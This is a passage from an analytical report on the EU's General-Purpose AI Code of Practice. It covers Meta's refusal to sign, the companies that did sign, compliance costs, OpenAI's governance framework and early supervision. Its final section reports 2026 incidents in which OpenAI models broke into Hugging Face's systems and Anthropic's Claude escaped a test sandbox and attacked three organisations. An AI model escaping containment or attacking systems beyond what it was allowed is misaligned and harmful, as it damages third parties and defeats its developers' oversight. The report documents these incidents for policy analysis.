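The Commission also rejected the broadest requests. Meta had called for pausing the Act's implementation and enforcement, without limiting the pause to high-risk systems. CCIA Europe wanted to delay the Act until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes or standards became available. For general-purpose models, that would have meant a delay until at least July 2026. While Parliament and the Council were considering the proposal, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, an unsigned paper in the German lobby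 register, asked them to pause the duties on these models until at least August 2028, but they did not.

The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations about their conduct, invited the companies and associations named in the analysis to reply. Its *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond. The centre also recorded that DigitalEurope and several others rejected claims by Corporate Europe Observatory, but those rejections concerned a second report, about lobbying against a planned law on addictive social media features. CCIA declined to comment on that second report.

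## Meta's refusal to sign

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the final text came out, Meta announced that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, made the announcement on LinkedIn and cited the letter the executives had published two weeks earlier. Meta was the first major platform to refuse, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*.

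### Kaplan's statement

Kaplan's post was a few sentences long. In the version published by TheFly, a financial news service, he wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He claimed that the Code introduced "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He said this overreach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. He gave no example of an uncertainty or of a measure that exceeded the Act's scope.

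The claim about legal uncertainty is hard to assess without an example. A company that refuses to sign still faces uncertainty, because it has to find out whether the AI Office accepts its own methods. But signing offers limited certainty too. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the AI Office will interpret the wording of a signatory's promises. Meta could reasonably have thought that signing would add legal questions to those the Act already raised.

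Trade associations had been making the second claim for months. It was accurate for a few measures, such as the procedure for copyright complaints, but "far beyond" is an exaggeration when applied to the final text as a whole.

Kaplan supported the third claim with the executives' letter. He wrote that 44 of Europe's largest businesses had signed it, and wrongly named Siemens and SAP among them. The letter is also weak evidence against the final Code, because it was written before that text was published and mentioned the Code only to say that it was late.

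European companies could still suffer if providers delayed their models or kept them out of the EU. In February 2025, Meta's public policy director, Chris Yiu, had already told an event in Stockholm that strict rules had held up the company's AI glasses in Europe (Nover, *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*). The Code cannot have caused that delay, because the Act's duties on models did not yet apply. The Code is voluntary and Meta rejects it, so it could delay Meta's models only indirectly, if the AI Office used it to judge companies that had not signed.

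### Which measures Meta objected to

Kaplan had used stronger language about the second draft. At a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February 2025, he called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said it added "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models" (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*). His July statement did not repeat the word "unworkable". The drafters had changed the text a great deal by then, but he did not credit them with any improvement.

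Meta's confidential paper on the second draft is known only from short extracts, but the German lobby register gives some idea of what the company wanted. In May and June 2025, Meta's German subsidiary sent a two-page paper to two ministries and to members of parliament. According to the summary in Lobbyregister's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2025), the subsidiary demanded a pause in implementing the AI Act, a better fit with the EU's copyright directive and Digital Services Act, and an extension of the enforcement process.

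On 5 September, seven weeks after refusing to sign, Meta sent the Economy Ministry another paper. According to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025), Meta wanted the Commission to revise and harmonise several documents, including the Code, the guidelines on general-purpose models and the transparency templates. Meta evidently expected the Code to affect it even though it had not signed. The register's summaries mention areas of law that concerned Meta, but no individual measure of the Code.

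The confidential *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, from a group of model providers, is much more specific. Because the the providers are unnamed, their objections cannot be attributed to Meta, but the paper shows why the second draft worried providers of open models. One measure would have made providers use their licences to require other companies to evaluate the systems they built. The group said that this contradicted open-source principles and would be "impossible to comply with". It also considered the cybersecurity commitment a poor fit for open models, and wrote that providers that do not run their own models cannot keep monitoring them after retirement.

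The group wanted to narrow the copyright measure against training on piracy websites, for instance so that developers could use such sites to improve piracy detection. It called deeper access for outside evaluators "a red line". By July the drafters had eased some of these requirements, including the measure on piracy sites.

### What was particular to Meta

Kaplan's remark about open-source models suggests one reason for Meta's refusal. In 2025 Meta let people download the weights of its Llama models. Once the weights are public, a provider can no longer see most of what people do with the model. Signatories to the Safety and Security chapter have to monitor their models after release and keep their safeguards adequate, which is easier for a company that runs its models on its own servers. The Act's exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk. Meta may therefore have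 expected the chapter to burden it more than competitors with closed models, but this is an inference, since Kaplan did not mention open models in July.

Mistral also releases model weights, and it signed. The comparison is imperfect because Mistral probably had fewer models near the threshold for systemic risk.

Copyright may have been another reason. Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice* reported Meta's refusal alongside the Code's rules against bypassing limits on web scraping and against collecting content from piracy sites. Authors had already sued Meta in the United States, alleging that it trained models on pirated books. Meta may not have wanted to make a public promise that rightsholders could quote against it. This too is an inference, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed despite facing similar lawsuits.

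Neither reason explains why Meta rejected the whole Code. By the time it refused, the Commission had clarified that companies could leave out individual chapters, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) noted. Meta could have skipped the Copyright chapter, the Safety and Security chapter or both, but it also turned down the Transparency chapter, which consists of one commitment built around a form.

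A political motive fits the complete refusal better. Meta was asking governments to pause the Act, and signing even one chapter would have weakened its case that the rules were not ready. Its opposition to EU regulation also predated the Code. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, the chief executives of Meta and Spotify, jointly criticised Europe's "risk-averse, complex regulation", according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. But Meta has not confirmed such a motive, and Mistral signed the Code even though it had also asked for a pause.

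### The providers that signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI. The 21 included the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, which, like Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025.

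OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* gave the most detailed explanation. The company said it would sign if the AI Board approved the text. It presented the Code as a continuation of its own practices, including its Preparedness Framework (a safety policy first published in 2023) and the system cards that describe the tests and limits of its major models. It also wanted compliance to be "as simple and streamlined as possible" for European startups.

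Most of the announcement, however, was about business. OpenAI used it to launch a European campaign for data centres, government partnerships and AI in schools, and said it had applied to join consortiums for EU-backed computing centres. A company seeking such public support had good reason to cooperate with the regulator. OpenAI later publicised its signature, describing itself in a January 2026 policy paper as the first American developer to sign (OpenAI, 2026).

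Anthropic supported the substance of the Code more openly. It had already called for rules that would make companies document how they identify, assess and reduce risks, and it said the Code's mandatory Frameworks would build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It also acknowledged that the industry was "still developing best practices" for assessing the systemic risks the Code covers, a problem Microsoft had used as an argument against detailed rules. Anthropic concluded that the Code had to stay flexible, noting that it had revised its own policy several times after trying it.

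On the day Meta refused to sign, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign but still needed "to read the documents" (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*). He said Microsoft wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. Microsoft did sign, although the final text kept several items it had asked the drafters to remove or make optional, including external assessment and harmful manipulation.

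Google announced on 30 July that it would sign. It had publicly criticised the draft in February, as Meta had, but now thought the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google still warned that the Act and the Code could discourage AI development in Europe by straying from EU copyright law, delaying approvals or revealing trade secrets. It signed all three chapters, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Kaplan's complaints in July were vaguer than Google's, so the two companies' public arguments cannot explain their different decisions.

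Amazon and Mistral also signed the whole Code, but neither appears to have explained its decision in similar detail.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In its statement of 31 July, it said that this part of the Act and the Code "promotes AI safety", while the others contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" (The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)). It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

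xAI's choice was surprising because it accepted the longest chapter, on safety, including the requirement for outside evaluators, and rejected the two short ones, on transparency and copyright. Trade associations had directed much of their criticism at the safety chapter. xAI's statement supports the complaint about copyright, but it is difficult to reconcile with the view that the safety measures were the Code's main obstacle to innovation. xAI did not explain what it found harmful in the Transparency chapter.

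### Whether the signatures show that the Code was workable

The Safety and Security chapter is most relevant to the few companies likely to have systemic-risk models. Most of them signed it, including some that had spent months asking for changes to it. A company with Google's or Microsoft's legal staff is unlikely to promise something it knows to be impossible, particularly when the Commission plans to check compliance. These signatures are therefore good evidence against the claim that the final chapter was infeasible.

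The signatures are weaker evidence of whether the Code was too burdensome, because a company may accept more paperwork than it considers reasonable to avoid a worse alternative. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Gil Gasiola thought the Code would be "the practical pathway for most providers" because other routes might attract more scrutiny.

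The pressure on companies to sign the Code was real but limited. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter it liked. American companies that wanted to refuse would also have had support from their own government, which had asked for the whole Act to be paused. Google signed but kept criticising the Code in public. These choices suggest that companies had alternatives, although a smaller provider with few lawyers would probably have found it harder to refuse than Meta did.

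Meta's February claim, made by Kaplan, was about the second draft, which still had KPIs and six-monthly reviews of whether providers followed their Frameworks. Companies signed a simpler text in July, but that does not show that the earlier one would have worked, or that the signatories can carry out every measure. The AI Office had promised a year of leniency, and signatories could withdraw, so they took on less risk than if they had faced fines from the first day.

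### What refusal changed

The Brussels Times reported that the Commission, replying to Meta, called the Code a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark" and warned that companies using other means to comply might face closer scrutiny. Refusing to sign is not an offence, and it does not release Meta from any duty in the Act. The table compares Meta's position with that of a company that signed all three chapters.

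| Subject | Full signatory | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under Articles 53 and 55 | Apply | Apply |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
| Showing compliance | Can rely on the Code | Must show that its own methods are adequate |
| First year, to August 2026 | Treated as acting in good faith if some commitments were unfinished | No such promise |
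| Setting a fine | Commission considers commitments made under the Code | No such commitments to consider |
| Applying the Code | Can work with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce | Outside the taskforce |
| Questions from companies building on a model | Normally answers within 14 days | Must provide the information the Act requires, but has not promised that deadline |

The signatories set up the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. If its members decide what counts as adequate evidence for a particular measure, Meta may later have to compare its own methods with an interpretation it did not help shape.

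Refusal also has advantages. Meta does not have to follow measures that go further than the Act requires, such as the copyright complaints procedure. It can rely on its own staff to test a model if it can persuade the AI Office that their work was good enough, and it can dispute whether a risk on the Code's mandatory list is systemic. These options are useful to a company with enough lawyers and researchers to defend its choices.

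Meta would still have to explain those choices. It published a safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. That version focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, so a comparison with the Code would have had to account for loss of control and harmful manipulation. Meta could answer that its models posed no systemic risk of either kind, but it would need evidence. It would therefore still have to do some of the paperwork that the Code requires, in a different form.

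Meta reported revenue of $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $225 billion and the maximum fine under the Act would be about $6.8 billion, although the Act uses the previous year's turnover. Signing the code would not have lowered this maximum, but it might have helped Meta argue for a smaller fine.

### Meta in 2026

Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, and it was still seeking to change the law. It sent the German digital ministry two more papers in February and March, while Parliament and the Council were working on the AI Omnibus. At the end of August, Lobbyregister's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026) still listed a request to pause implementation of the Act. The Omnibus had left the duties on general-purpose models in place, and by the end of August the Commission had been able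 to enforce them for new models for four weeks.

Those enforcement powers do not yet cover all of Meta's models. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply, including the Llama models Meta had released by then. Newer models get no extension. Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator, in July 2026. If its training used more than the 10^23 operations set in the Commission's guidelines, it probably counts as a general-purpose model, and Meta already needs technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content for it. The systemic-risk duties would apply only if the model also met a much higher test.

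On 28 July 2026 Meta announced that it was signing a different EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026) reported that Google, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it too. This code supports the AI Act's Article 50, on transparency about AI-generated content such as deepfakes. It does not cover model documentation, copyright policies or systemic risk, so signing it did not reverse Meta's 2025 refusal to sign the General-Purpose AI Code.

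The labelling code is demanding. According to PPC Land, signatories must put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images, audio and video. They must also watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, although the code acknowledges that this may be less reliable for shorter passages. Anyone from an ordinary user to a public authority must be able to check content with a detection tool, which companies of Meta's size must provide free. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, such as Muse Image, had until 2 December to meet the Act's marking rules.

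Markus Reinisch, Meta's vice-president of public policy for Europe, said that signing the transparency code reflected a principle Meta had followed since February 2024, when it announced its approach to labelling AI content on its platforms. He also warned against a "growing array of different labels and disclosures" and additional "regulatory complexity for providers" (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). Google had given a similar warning when it signed four days earlier.

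Meta did not explain why it signed the labelling code but not the general-purpose AI code, but two differences probably mattered. Meta was already labelling AI content and working on common technical standards with other companies, so it had less to change under the labelling code. It also had more to gain from signing that code. PPC Land noted that companies that do not sign it may have to justify their methods separately to authorities in different member states, whereas under the rules for general-purpose models, Meta has to convince only the Commission.

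## How the Code's demands compared with what developers did

Existing practice may have made the labelling code easier for Meta to sign. It can also be used to test the claim that the General-Purpose AI Code was burdensome, because the Safety and Security chapter should have burdened companies mainly where it asked for something they were not already doing.

### Precedents in companies' own policies

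Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, published a day after the final Code. For each measure in the third draft's sixteen commitments for systemic-risk models, they looked for relevant passages in companies' public documents, such as safety policies and model cards. They covered more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

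This makes it hard to argue that the draft was foreign to the industry. But a passage on the same subject may commit a company to much less than the measure does. A company might write that it consults outside experts where appropriate, while the draft required an external assessment before release unless an exemption applied. Stelling and colleagues warned that their comparison did not indicate legal compliance, and they took no position on what the Code or the companies' policies should contain. Five companies out of more than a dozen can also be a minority, and they need not be the same five for each measure.

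In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company combining the best practices from all twelve policies would have scored 54%.

The scores are low partly because the SaferAI researchers took their demanding criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risks for decades. They scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and acknowledged that scoring involved judgement. The percentages do not measure compliance with the Code, but several of the weakest areas correspond to requirements in the final chapter.

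| Final chapter | Published policies in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Search for risks beyond the four named ones | Most companies scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks |
| Define measurable risk tiers and decide which are acceptable | Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept |
| Make someone responsible for monitoring risk, such as a Chief Risk Officer | The median score for having such an executive was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75% |
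| Make someone responsible for checking that risk management works | Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit |
| Reduce the risk of losing control of a model | Companies mostly described open research questions |

The Code added much more work under some measures than others. Companies' policies already concentrated on named dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the parts of the chapter on those dangers required few new kinds of work. Most companies had not previously searched for other risks or given someone independent responsibility for risk.

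A company that adopted the best practices of its rivals would have scored 75% on governance, where the median was 20%, but only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggested that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed. Companies therefore had a stronger case when they called the science immature than when they objected to rules on internal responsibility, because steps such as appointing a risk officer do not depend on better science.

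### Estimates of the cost

The companies wrote almost nothing about money in their submissions on the Code. The closest estimate comes from The Future Society, a think tank that wanted stricter rules. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), published shortly before the final negotiations on the AI Act, estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's proposal for these models. The think tank considered this the most demanding version under discussion.

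| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | About €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | About €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | About €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The middle row is the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, where internal evaluations make up roughly half of the cost. The Future Society assumed that a company would need five extra staff for four months, paid at San Francisco rates. It estimated external evaluation at about €138,000, which would cover a second attempt if the model failed the first. It put documentation and quality management at €360,000, based on the Commission's 2021 estimates for high-risk systems.

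The Future Society called these costs negligible and its assumptions conservative. Some of the assumptions were conservative, such as the salaries. But it compared the cost of compliance with the full price of the chips and other hardware needed to train a model, even though developers use the same chips for many models. If only a tenth of that investment were assigned to one model, compliance at the threshold would cost about 4% of the model's share, instead of 0.42% of the full investment.

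The estimate also leaves out much of what the Code later required. It covers evaluations, documentation and quality management, but not protecting model weights from well-equipped hackers, monitoring models after release, reporting incidents or updating Model Reports. Security could easily cost more than everything the estimate covers, although companies have commercial reasons to protect their models anyway.

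The Future Society described its figures as "back-of-the-envelope calculations", and they are not a reliable estimate of the Code's cost. They suggest that testing and documenting a large model takes a small team some months, which is plausible for a company spending hundreds of millions of euros.

Estimating the total cost from a cost per company would also require knowing how many companies the chapter covers. In December 2023, The Future Society counted two private-sector models above the threshold, one from OpenAI and another, unconfirmed, from Inflection. By March 2025, Epoch AI counted about 25 models. The chairs wrote the chapter with 5 to 15 providers in mind. In *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission refers only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models".

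A useful estimate would need staff hours and outside spending for each commitment, separating work the company already did from work it added for the Code. It would distinguish setup costs from annual running costs and record any delayed releases. It would need figures from companies of different sizes, because a fixed cost of €1 million is a much greater burden for a small laboratory that has just crossed the threshold than for Google. Model Reports already describe the time and resources that outside evaluators received, so the AI Office has some of this information for one of the most disputed measures. It could publish averages without identifying any company.

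### What OpenAI added to its safety policy

A company that already had a safety policy did not have to write its Framework from scratch. In August 2025, five weeks after the Commission published the Code, METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, released *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that any company could copy freely. The template follows the final chapter closely, although METR did not promise that it met every requirement.

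METR was able to supply wording for most of the chapter. For example, its sample risk tier for cyber offence is a model that solves half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. It left blanks where a company would have to do its own work, including the risk tier for harmful manipulation and forecasts, with date ranges and reasoning, of when the company's models would reach higher risk tiers.

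OpenAI already had more safety practices in place than most companies. It published system cards, had a Preparedness Framework (revised in 2025), and used its Red Teaming Network to bring in outside experts to help test its models.

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, while the new document dealt with specific legal duties. The new document is the public summary of the Framework that the company keeps for the Code. It is also the safety policy required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, so OpenAI could use some of the same work for both laws.

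| Subject | What OpenAI already had | What it set out in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | The Preparedness Framework | Three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation |
| Reports on models | Public system cards | A separate Model Report, with a decision every six months on whether to update it for the most capable models |
| Outside experts | The Red Teaming Network | Independent evaluators whom OpenAI "may" consult |
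| Responsibility | Rules on release decisions in the Preparedness Framework | Oversight of systemic risk by the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary |
| Review of the policy | Revised in 2025 | An assessment at least every 12 months, with a plan to correct any breaches |

Most of what the Code added was administrative. OpenAI had to fit its existing work into a legal format, assign duties to its European company and repeat certain checks on a schedule. This supports the industry's complaint that the Code would create more paperwork, but the published document is only 20 pages long.

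Some of that paperwork is clearly useful. Stelling and colleagues found that companies sometimes weakened their safety policies without explaining why, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the changes were justified. OpenAI now promises to publish important changes to the new document, and its reasons for them, within 30 days.

The document is least developed on manipulation, the risk that Microsoft had wanted removed from the mandatory list. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor how people use its models after release instead of testing for the risk beforehand. OpenAI had worked on a safety policy for three years without defining a measurable tier for manipulation, and METR had not defined one either. Microsoft's objection that manipulation is hard to assess in a model by itself therefore looks stronger than it did in 2025. Companies may still be able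 to test for it, since METR listed two studies of persuasion as possible starting points.

Elsewhere, OpenAI's wording is looser than the Code's. METR's template repeats the chapter's commitment to external evaluations, but OpenAI writes that its outside input "may include" independent evaluators. OpenAI's published summary contains no forecasts of when its models will reach higher tiers. It also names only the four mandatory risks and does not explain what OpenAI concluded about others, such as discrimination. The public therefore cannot use the summary to check whether OpenAI follows the chapter. None of this proves a breach, because the full Framework goes to the AI Office and may be more specific.

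OpenAI has not complained about the cost. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (July 2026), it presented its compliance as a continuation of its long-standing practices and asked for rules to remain "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". Companies have reason to understate the work when advertising their compliance and to overstate it when lobbying against a draft. OpenAI is also one of the largest developers, so its experience is weak evidence of the burden on small ones.

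### Supervision since signing

Most of what happened after companies signed the Code took place in private. The Signatory Taskforce appears to have published little about its discussions. The AI Office began with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, where it discusses a provider's risk assessments and safeguards and suggests improvements. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission called these talks its "first tool of choice" and planned to continue them after its enforcement powers began in August 2026.

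On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* calls the request "not as simple as the title may suggest". Mätzler, who wrote it, is a partner at Prighter, a firm that represents providers. He described the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office now expected companies to have checked which rules applied to their models, drafted their documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions.

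Those questions covered several measures that companies had fought over. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv reported in *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that only some of the most advanced developers received these requests, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others. Cooperation may therefore have spared some companies a formal request. This fits the Commission's promise that signing would mean less administrative work, although Virkkunen did not name the companies or say whether they had signed.

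The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about copyright, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

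The training-data summary is one of the Act's lighter duties and requires no new research, so the workload is unlikely to be why some companies skipped it. They may have wanted to hide their data sources from competitors or from rightsholders who could sue. Some may not have owed a summary yet because they had only older models.

Companies' complaints about unclear rules have held up better. On 28 October 2026, more than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for risk inside a company. The abstract lists four roles that a provider must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that it works. The study concentrates on how to divide these roles because "the need for clarification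 is greatest here".

The Commission's own publication has to apply several methods of legal interpretation to one commitment out of ten, so companies were right to expect some uncertainty. The study also offers priorities and a detailed checklist, which should save smaller providers some legal work. But a checklist can make a flexible commitment more rigid if the AI Office starts to expect every item on it.

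### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the whole Code. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Two months before it disclosed the breach, OpenAI had written in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models ran in closed environments with limited connections to the outside. The breach does not make this statement false, because it appears in a list of protections against insiders and "by default" allows exceptions. But anyone who relied on the document would have trusted the barrier too much. A model from Anthropic, whose safety policy had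 scored highest in the SaferAI study, also got out.

The incidents show that a regulator cannot judge a company's safety from its policies alone, which is a reason for the AI Office to ask about evaluators' access and security in practice. They do not show that signing the Code made companies less careful, because Borak also mentioned a hacking incident involving a model from Meta, which had not signed, and other companies may have had undisclosed breaches.

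It is less clear how well the reporting system worked. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article by the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach from "a company blog post". But Euractiv had reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI gave notice after publishing the post, or if the Commission did not pass the notice on to Parliament.

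In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. It had not announced a formal investigation by 6 December.

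Whether the Act covers the incidents is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of models that escape a testing environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contested the Act's reach. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

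One of the industry's successes was the removal of the third draft's separate assessment of each new model during development. The assessment might not have prevented either breach, but it would have given the AI Office a regular account of risks at the stage where both occurred. If the lawyers are right about the research exemption, a company that neglected the lighter tests still required during development could break its commitment under the Code without violating the Act.
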